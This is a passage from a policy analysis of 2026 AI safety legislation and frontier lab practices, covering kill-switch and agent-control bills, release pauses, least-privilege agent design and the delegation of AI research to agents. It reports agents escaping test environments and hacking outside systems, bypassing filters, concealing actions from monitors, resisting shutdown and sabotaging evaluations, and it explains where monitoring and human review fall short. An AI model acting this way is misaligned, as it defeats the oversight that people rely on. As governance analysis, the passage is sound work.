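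The duty of care would apply from the start of a project, but a developer can't be sure what counts as reasonable until an official or a court decides. The blocking power would give a definite answer about one model, but only at the end, and only if somebody competent has tested it. The negotiators disagreed about who should do the testing. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats. A law confined to those threats would leave out loss of control, even though the Hugging Face incident had done much to put the senators under pressure to act.

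The Senate talks had stalled by 29 September. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) thought it unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November elections. Afterwards, Cruz still hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. Under it, the government could block a model's release or use only if there was a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* adds that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators, registered with the Commerce Department but paid by the developers,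 would have to report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The department would then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order a suspension, and no other agency could suspend a model.

A judge's approval protects companies from arbitrary decisions, and Anthropic had recently lost access to its models without one. The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. A model that makes it slightly easier for anyone to build a weapon may raise the danger for years without making an attack imminent on the day of release. Based on what investigators have reported, the Hugging Face break-in would not have come near either figure. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House.

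### Two release decisions at OpenAI

For now, the developer decides how to stage access to a powerful model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full hacking abilities. OpenAI began the wider release two days later with a version that, according to its launch announcement, refuses advanced hacking requests.

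Reuters, citing a Wall Street Journal report, wrote on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Both decisions look responsible, and the second must have cost OpenAI money. But OpenAI set the thresholds and judged the results, and no American law would have stopped it from deciding differently. A release law could have required an outside test of whether the public version of Astra withholds the dangerous functions. It could also have set criteria for who joins the small group and specified what OpenAI must show before it brings GPT-6.1 Astra back. The outcome might have been the same in both cases, but the law would matter most when a less cautious company gets the same test results and wants to release anyway.

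A slow regulator could also keep useful tools from people who defend computer networks, because they want the same functions as attackers.

### Pauses that companies chose themselves

Some companies have also stopped work before release. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. It announced the two-week pause on 18 August and held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

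A broader pause followed in late September, after an agent in an OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models with tools, and that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop for weeks and survive. But they are a weak substitute for law, since each came after something had gone wrong and the company alone decided what to stop and when to restart. Promises to pause in future have also proved unreliable. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

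A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and the danger remains if they carry on. In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI also agreed with the call to slow down. A company can keep the promise about evaluators by itself, but coordinating the pace is much harder, partly because competitors who agree to produce less may break antitrust law. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination of this kind, Crowell & Moring report. If Congress ordered everyone to slow down, the companies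 would not need a private agreement.

### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill would permanently prohibit developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains as forced dissolution.

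The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. In Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar stressed that the bill also targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

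What the ban covers depends on its definition of superintelligence, which changed within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, or that somebody could easily modify to reach that level. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same day, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means a system about as capable as a person at most intellectual work. If Astra is that capable, the ban might have covered a product already on sale.

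By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, they described a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. This later wording is narrower, but a developer would still need to know which domains count and whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. Computers passed people at arithmetic and chess long ago, so a system could approach "most" one field at a time, with no clear point at which it crosses the threshold.

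The bill's alternative test covers any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. This is closer to what people fear, but it is very hard to apply because no safe experiment could confirm that a system has that ability. Inspectors would have to infer it from lesser abilities. The best way to handle the definition problem is probably to let the new department set measurable warning signs well below superintelligence and stop development when a system reaches them. That would make the ban easier to enforce, but it would also forbid many systems that are not superintelligent.

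The bill is unlikely to become law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but their majorities of 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. Trump has told the United Nations that his government will encourage superintelligence and not restrain it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports a bill in the UK with the same aim.

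### The case for stopping

Much of the case for stopping has come from people who build or study these systems. Altman said OpenAI had needed more time "to catch up with safety, alignment, and security", as Common Dreams reported. Amodei has estimated a one in four chance that AI's future goes very badly. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work behind modern AI, estimates a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

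Those numbers are personal judgements, and there are no past cases to check them against. But the argument holds even if they are much too high. Societies usually make technology safe by learning from accidents, but nobody could learn from an accident that permanently ended human control. Even a one or two percent risk of such an accident would therefore justify a considerable delay, if the delay reduced the risk.

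A pause could reduce it by giving legislation and safety research time to catch up. Phil Aroneanu directs Irreplaceable, which in December began a campaign to halt all frontier development, modelling it on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reported his argument that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. Safety researchers would also gain time, but the Sanders-Casar pause would end once the new department had rules in place, even if researchers had not yet learned to control the systems.

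A legal pause would also solve the problem that no company wants to stop first. In a 2023 letter, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to impose one if the companies would not act. No major developer stopped, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched xAI the same year. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other countries and companies paused too, and Dario Amodei took a similar position in February, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office.

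### The case against, and some replies

Opponents of a pause usually argue first that if American companies stop and Chinese ones don't, the most powerful systems will still arrive, only later and under a government that Americans trust even less. Supporters answer that Chinese leaders wouldn't survive a loss of control over AI either. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, told Common Dreams that giving up on international policy too early is "a loser attitude". Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants the US to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China.

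Hassabis and Amodei offered to slow down if others did the same, whereas the Sanders-Casar pause would begin in the US while diplomats were still seeking agreements abroad. Until they reached them, the US would rely on export controls to keep advanced chips from Chinese developers, and those controls have had gaps. Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the Commerce Department did not issue a rule against this loophole until November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. A short pause might reduce the American lead only slightly, but a pause with no fixed end would be much riskier with controls like these.

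Any agreement with China would also need a way for each side to check that the other was not secretly training a better model. A large data centre is easy to find, but from outside, a forbidden training run can look much like the ordinary work of answering users' questions. In a separate bill, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a moratorium on building new AI data centres, which would be far easier to enforce because inspectors can see a construction site. However, companies could still train models in the data centres they already have, and better algorithms would keep increasing what they could do with that computing power. The moratorium would also block data centres that run harmless services.

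Another objection to a pause or ban is the loss of benefits. Supporters of rapid development expect superintelligent systems to help cure diseases, address climate change and make discoveries that would otherwise take centuries. Fithian replies that nobody would have to give up existing AI, and that society could use a pause to adapt to it. This is a good answer for a pause of a year or two, but it is less convincing for a permanent ban, which would give up the benefits of superintelligence even if researchers later found a safe way to build it. *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, quotes an earlier statement, signed by Hinton and others, that avoids this problem. It calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A ban with that condition would be easier to defend than the permanent one in the bill.

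Others reject the premise. Trump has called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax". Physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein also doesn't think superintelligence is coming, and sees the people who control AI as the real danger. If she is right, a ban on superintelligence would prohibit something no one can build. The pause would still halt ordinary progress, and it wouldn't stop a government from using existing systems to watch its citizens.

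### Harm before release

A release rule, however strict, has no effect on what a model does before anyone asks to release it. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, so a regulator's power to block releases would not have applied to it. Other companies have had similar incidents. Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside evaluators and gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, MeriTalk reports. A Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access during testing.

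All of these incidents happened during tests, which complicates the usual call for more testing before release. To find out how dangerous a model is, evaluators may have to switch off its safeguards and give it tools and a reason to attack something. If the test is poorly contained, it can cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. A law that requires testing should therefore also set a containment standard that developers must meet before any testing begins.

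Some of the measures described above do apply before release. The EU Code calls for checks during development, but its duties rest on an Act concerned mainly with models that companies put on the market, so it is open to dispute whether they cover a model that a company keeps internal. The duty of care in the Senate draft might cover such a model if a court accepted that it was a "product". Both the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders-Casar bill would let the government stop development. Officials could use that power in time only if they knew what was happening inside the company, and in July even OpenAI's leaders did not know what their agents were doing.

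## Limits on what AI agents may do, including inside the companies that build them

Limits on an agent apply whether or not the model behind it goes on sale. They are possible because the people who deploy a system partly decide how much autonomy it has. A company can put a model in a chat window, where it only produces text and a person decides what to do with that text. The company can also connect the same model to a command line, a customer database and a payment account, and let it work overnight. The model is equally capable in both cases, but it can do far more damage in the second.

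### Setting limits for one coding assistant

Stix and colleagues turn deployment context, affordances and permissions into a checklist for anyone who deploys an agent, such as a retailer that wants a coding assistant to fix faults in its online shop.

The retailer first has to decide whether the assistant's deployment context is high-stakes. Stix and colleagues give critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples, and an online shop is none of these. The retailer then has to look for failures that could spread to other systems. If the shop automatically orders stock from suppliers, one bad edit could send out thousands of orders before anyone notices. The retailer can remove that danger by giving the assistant a copy of the shop with no connection to the suppliers.

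Next, the retailer checks whether the task requires each of the assistant's affordances, which are the resources and connections it could use. The assistant needs the shop's code and a way to run tests, but not staff email or real customers' records. The retailer then considers everything that the remaining affordances make possible. A command line, for example, lets the assistant run tests, but also delete files and install software. The assistant can't work without the command line, so the retailer has to use permissions to limit what the assistant can do with it.

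Least privilege here means that the assistant may read all the code, change a separate copy and run tests, but may not put changes live. The retailer can widen these permissions later if the benefit outweighs the loss of oversight. For example, letting the assistant run tests without asking saves hours at little risk, while letting it update the live shop at night saves only a few minutes and could stop customers from paying. The retailer could have someone other than the assistant's user decide on any change to its permissions, in case the assistant talks its user into granting more access.

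These limits would be useful even if researchers could make models reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, because the models could still malfunction. Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to move agents into riskier settings with wider access. Eventually, they argue, society will reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability for a single malfunction to cause loss of control. The argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how likely this outcome is. Whether or not they are right, the retailer can prevent a faulty assistant from breaking the live shop by giving it no access to it.

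### Approval, and rules that depend on earlier steps

Some of an agent's actions are easier to undo than others. The retailer can reverse a change to the separate copy in seconds, but it can't take back an email and may never recover a mistaken payment. A sensible policy therefore lets the agent take reversible steps freely and requires a person's approval for irreversible ones. Whether an action is reversible depends on the setting. For example, a deleted file can be restored if a backup exists.

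Least privilege and approval can both be written as a fixed list of what the agent may always do, what it must ask about and what it may never do. Such a list fails when two harmless actions are harmful in combination. Suppose the retailer has another agent that handles complaints, and it has to read customers' records and email outside firms such as couriers. If it reads a batch of records and emails them to an outsider, it has leaked personal data without doing anything its list forbids. Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but the agent could no longer do its job.

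*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) uses this pairing of a database and an outside email to argue that rules should consider the whole sequence of an agent's steps. A rule could let the complaints agent send outside emails as usual until it reads customer records, then require approval for any it sends during the rest of that task.

Kaptein and colleagues express such rules as a function. Before each step, software outside the agent estimates:

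probability of a violation = f(agent, steps so far, proposed step, state of the organisation)

The organisation can block a step or refer it to a person if the probability of a violation is too high. A fixed list is a special case of this check that ignores the agent's earlier steps. Written instructions to the agent only make a violation less likely. Checks built into the agent are also weak, because an agent that can write and run code could in principle change them.

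The function includes the state of the organisation because several agents can break a rule together. In an investment bank, advisers must not share information about confidential deals with traders. If an advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then asks a trading agent for help, the request may pass on confidential information even though each agent kept to its own permissions. Only software that follows both agents can detect this.

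Kaptein and colleagues propose a concept but report no experiments, and two of the three list a company, Kyvvu, as an affiliation. Their function depends on accurate probabilities, and they acknowledge that estimating these well is an unsolved problem. They also warn that blocking one route can push an agent towards another that nobody foresaw. A legislator could not write one list of forbidden sequences that suits both a bank and a retailer. A law could more realistically require companies in high-stakes settings to record their agents' steps, set rules that take those records into account, and enforce the rules with software that the agents can't alter.

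### The AI Kill Switch Act

Somebody has to be able to stop an agent that is already doing damage. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a print dated 13 July, sets out how the law would work. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports the same thresholds and penalties for the introduced version.

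The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If regulators read that phrase as meaning a single model, the law would not cover a new model until the year after it earned that much. The Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions within 90 days and then every year, so it could close this gap and adjust for the falling cost of training.

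Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend a single account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The department would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its functions, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. These milder measures could be very important if a hospital or power company relied on the model.

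A company would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after becoming aware of it. This means any of the following, if it happens outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
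- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

After such an incident, the department could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a complete shutdown. It would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order. Anthropic's draft bill, by contrast, would require a judge's approval before any suspension. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

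The loss-of-control definition sets no minimum level of damage, so it could produce a flood of reports about minor incidents, as could the one in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The bill's power to give orders, by contrast, is narrow. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the July print would let the department give an order only after deciding that an incident had already occurred.

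The bill might not have applied to the break-in that gave it momentum. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, while the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. Government lawyers could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face, because the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) as taking place "in a controlled environment". But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill's text does not define. The sponsors could fix this by excluding only the effects that stay inside the test environment.

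### What a shutdown duty can achieve

A shutdown duty, like withdrawal after release, works only on copies of a model that the developer controls. To shut those copies down, the company would have to decide in advance who can give the order, which machines to stop and what to do about customers who depend on the service.

A switch also doesn't help until somebody decides to use it, and OpenAI's leaders did not yet understand what was happening during the July attack. The reporting deadline would not have helped either, since it would have given OpenAI until 4 August, 15 days after its discovery on 20 July. Fifteen days may be reasonable for a full report, but it is too long for a first warning about an agent that can break into a company over a weekend.

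According to Semafor, capable models may also resist a shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. Least privilege reduces this risk, since an agent with no access to the systems that control its servers has less opportunity to interfere with them. A shutdown law would therefore work better alongside limits on agents' access than in place of them.

The bill, H.R. 9917, is in the House Homeland Security Committee. On 9 November, Lieu told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it before the current session ends in January. If it doesn't, he would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where he will have more influence as the newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus. Its prospects in the Senate are less clear. In September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported plans for a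 Senate version, but senators then expected none of the AI bills to move. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory kill switches, but describes the timing of any law as uncertain while Democrats control Congress and a Republican is president.

### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Many organisations don't know which agents are running on their networks. An employee may have started one, or a supplier may have built one into its software. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to address this with the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to write standards for finding and controlling agents.

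According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would show organisations how to keep a continuous inventory of their agents, verify who built and operates each one, watch for agents that go outside their approved limits, and withdraw an agent's access at any time. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the standards would include tamper-proof logs of what agents do. Any rule that depends on an agent's earlier steps needs such logs.

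NIST would have a year to finish the standards, and most organisations could ignore them. The main pressure would come from government purchasing, because federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply the safeguards when they buy and deploy agents. NIST already produces voluntary guidelines on agents, so the bill would mostly add a deadline and that purchasing requirement. Its supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which could profit by selling tools that meet the standards.

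An inventory would help a bank that has lost track of its agents. It would help a frontier developer less, because staff there know they are running thousands of agents but struggle to notice what the agents do. The parts on monitoring and withdrawing access are more relevant to a developer, but it would have to follow them only if it sold to the government. Otherwise, following them would be voluntary.

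It is unclear whether the bill has been formally introduced. Gottheimer's office announced its introduction on 9 September, but a week later WLRN listed it among bills that lawmakers had only announced.

### AI agents that do AI research

Neither bill would do much about agents that a frontier developer uses only for its own work. If such a developer used the same coding assistant as the retailer, the assistant might edit the code that trains the next model. The model and the type of task would be the same, but Stix and colleagues call this setting high-stakes.

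*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, November 2026), also from Apollo Research, describes how far this has gone. "Handoff" is the paper's term for the gradual delegation of AI research to agents inside the companies. It would be complete once agents developed their successors with no human direction, review or authorisation.

Pistillo and colleagues worry that an agent with goals its developer did not intend could help train the next model to share those goals, or interfere with the tests that would reveal the problem. The new model, more capable than the last, could do the same for its successor, in what they call a "misalignment cycle". The cycle depends on testers failing to recognise a badly trained model, and there is some evidence that they can fail. According to the paper, standard tests recently could not distinguish production models from models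 that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. However, nobody has observed a full cycle. Pistillo and colleagues see a "significant chance" that a company will hand control of its research to such an agent, but they give no figure.

Handoff has three components, and they have advanced at very different rates.

The first is doing the work, such as writing research code and preparing training data. By November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 90 percent of the code added to the company's main codebase. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour.

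The second component is reviewing the agents' work. AI monitors now do most of this review, and people look mainly at the cases the monitors send them. OpenAI's reports imply that it escalated between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of its agents' internal coding sessions for review.

The third, and least advanced, is deciding what to research and whether to go ahead with something serious, such as a large training run or the release of a model. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February, based on ratings by its own models. In one project, agents designed every experiment and people only set the direction.

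"Leads" means that an agent completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct and approve the result. The 26 percent therefore does not show that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and release decisions to agents, although Pistillo and colleagues take it as a sign of this in their summary. Later in the paper, they write that people still make the most consequential decisions.

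They expect this to change because human steps slow down the rest of the work. Suppose human steps take 20 percent of a project's time and agents do the rest. Even with infinitely fast agents, the project could go only five times as fast, because the human steps would take as long as before. Cutting the human share to 10 percent raises the limit to ten times, and cutting it to 5 percent raises it to twenty. Each human step a company removes therefore brings a bigger gain than the one before. Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, so the temptation to remove human steps is already considerable.

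Pistillo and colleagues write that frontier developers expect to complete the handoff between 2027 and 2028. They cite a newsletter by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and OpenAI's account of its research plans. One person's forecast and another company's target are weak evidence for a date, but they show that both companies take the prospect seriously.

### How much of this work people read

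The paper's most striking figures concern transcripts, the records of what agents did in each session. Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, which is about one or two in every thousand. The total follows from those two numbers:

- at two flags per thousand, 100,000 ÷ 0.002 = 50 million transcripts a week;
- at one flag per thousand, 100,000 ÷ 0.001 = 100 million transcripts a week.

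Human reviewers read about 50 of the flagged transcripts, or one in 2,000. That is between one in a million and one in two million of all transcripts.

Anthropic has not published the total. Pistillo and colleagues calculated it from figures in two of the company's reports that cover only its most-used internal platform. If the two reports counted transcripts differently, the total could be far off. The 50 also include only the transcripts that reach dedicated safety reviewers. Engineers who check their own agents' work presumably read many more.

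Even so, people read very little of the record, and no company could hire enough staff to read 50 million transcripts a week. This isn't necessarily negligent, since most of the transcripts probably record routine programming and a good filter could pick out the 50 that matter. But outsiders cannot tell how good the filter is. AI monitors may have the same blind spots as the agents they watch, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the later stages, in which AI summarises the flagged cases and people review them.

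### Measuring the handoff

Pistillo and colleagues want a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a reporting standard quickly. They suggest measures for review and for two kinds of decision-making: setting the direction of research and authorising major steps.

| Part of the handoff | What to find out | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Whether anybody catches a problem | Share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and people |
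| Review | How fast people respond | Time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a fix |
| Direction of research | How independently agents work | Level of automation for each type of task, with a note of any line of research that AI leads throughout |
| Direction of research | What agents can use | Computing power that agents can spend without approval, and their access to training runs and tests |
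| Authorisation | Which decisions people keep | A list of the decisions that only people may make |
| Authorisation | Whether people think for themselves | Share of deliberately flawed proposals from agents that people reject |
| Authorisation | Whether the limits hold | A description of every case in which an agent made a reserved decision |

Planted flaws are the most useful of these, because they test whether review works instead of counting how much is done. A company might insert a harmful change into code and see whether anybody notices. American airports already do something similar by adding images of fake weapons to screeners' X-ray displays. Apollo has run such tests on AI monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it has experience with the method and may have an interest in seeing it spread. No company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers. Such a test would probably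 overstate how well they perform, since people pay closer attention when they suspect they are being tested.

Response time matters because an agent keeps working while people decide what to do. In a case OpenAI disclosed in September, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Fast alerts are of limited use if staff lack the authority or confidence to act on them.

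Pistillo and colleagues also worry about a surge of alarms. If one incident produced 5,000 alarms and people could review only 50 a week, the review would take 100 weeks. This is a worst case, as Pistillo and colleagues partly concede in a footnote, because a company would surely assign more reviewers in an emergency. Staff could also stop a whole group of agents without reading every transcript. A lengthening delay would still be a useful warning for a government that can order a shutdown.

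The measure of automation by task would show whether AI-led work is spread across projects or concentrated in a few, which company-wide averages hide. An average of about 10 percent could mean that AI leads a tenth of the work in each of ten research projects, with people involved in all of them, or that it leads one project from start to finish, with very little human direction, and none of the others. Anthropic's 26 percent could describe either situation, or anything in between.

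None of these metrics limits what agents may do, so a company could report that its agents approve every new model and still meet the standard. Reporting is a reasonable start while nobody knows what a safe level would be, but regulators could already require that humans, not agents, make a few decisions, such as whether to weaken the monitoring of agents or deploy a new model inside the company. Anthropic is considering human approval for "certain decisions" as agents take on more research, but has not announced which ones.

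### When approval becomes routine

Requiring human approval may achieve little if people approve whatever they see. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a large group of agents produces more requests than people can properly consider, and that a reviewer with a lot of text to read and little time may approve requests without scrutiny. Approving one step also does nothing about a violation that happened several steps earlier.

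People are easily led even when they have a real choice. In a trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, each participant's AI agent had secret instructions to favour one option, and participants chose that option 86 percent of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agents' influence, but it is still worryingly high. Staff at a frontier developer may also find proposals harder to judge as agents take over more abstract decisions, such as which research questions deserve attention.

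One response is to ask people for approval less often. Kaptein and colleagues want software to check the whole sequence of steps first, decide whether a request needs human review, and show the reviewer the relevant history. The retailer could approve one finished set of changes before it goes live, with a record of everything the assistant touched, instead of approving forty separate commands. Fixed limits can also replace some of this review. If the assistant has no permission to delete customer records, nobody has to notice and refuse a request to delete them.

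When reviewers see fewer requests, they rely more on the software that selects and summarises them, and they can't object to anything the summary leaves out. The proposal to plant flawed requests partly addresses this, because a company that sends them through the whole process will learn whether the software hides them or the reviewers approve them. It can then retrain the reviewers, change the summaries or slow the work down. But staff can plant only the kinds of flaw they know how to invent, so a good score would give little assurance about research that the reviewers no longer understand.

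## Disclosure, incident reports and outside audits

Officials see even less of what a frontier developer's agents do than the company's own reviewers see, and most of what they learn comes from the company. Three states have passed laws requiring developers to disclose more. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois gives companies until 2028 to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor.

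The laws are similar because the states borrowed from one another. The law firm Davis Polk writes that New York's governor approved the RAISE Act on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that Illinois modelled much of its law on the other two but went further by requiring audits.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
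|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Yes, with yearly updates | Yes | Yes, from 2028, with a yearly review |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Who can seek a penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | Attorney general |

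### Safety plans

The company writes its own safety plan, and anyone can read it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists ten subjects the plan must address. They include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using a model internally, such as the model getting around oversight.

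The law doesn't set an acceptable level of danger. It requires the company to follow whatever plan it has written, and the company can change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February, Anthropic weakened its own rules by dropping its pledge to pause development. This law would have allowed that, as long as Anthropic explained the change.

A large developer must also publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Illinois forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. This gives the attorney general grounds to act if a plan turns out to be false, but only after someone discovers that it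 is.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scores SB 53 against ten principles, such as safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. The principles come from a framework broader than what the legislature attempted, so a low score was likely. But the analysis also raises the question of whether a law built on disclosure can deal with catastrophic risk at all, which is fair to ask about all three states. A published plan helps only if some reader can tell that it is inadequate and has the power to act.

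The most useful disclosures may be confidential ones. In both California and Illinois, large developers confidentially send the state summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. Illinois expects these every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer proposes. The jump in the share of Anthropic's research that Claude "leads" took about six months, so officials on a quarterly schedule would have received about two summaries in that time.

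### Incident reports

Companies must report what the laws call a "critical safety incident". Illinois recognises four kinds:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or suffers an injury as a result;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage;
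- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The Hugging Face break-in probably doesn't fit any of the first three. Investigators reported no deaths or injuries, and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. It arguably fits the fourth, because the agents set up an unauthorised message board and escaped their isolation, but a lawyer for OpenAI could say that they hid nothing from the company, which had failed to look. Under this definition, the worst incident of its kind on record might not have required a report. The AI Kill Switch Act's definition is too broad, since it would count any unintended goal outside structured testing. A better definition might cover any case where an agent breaks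 into a system outside the company, whatever the damage.

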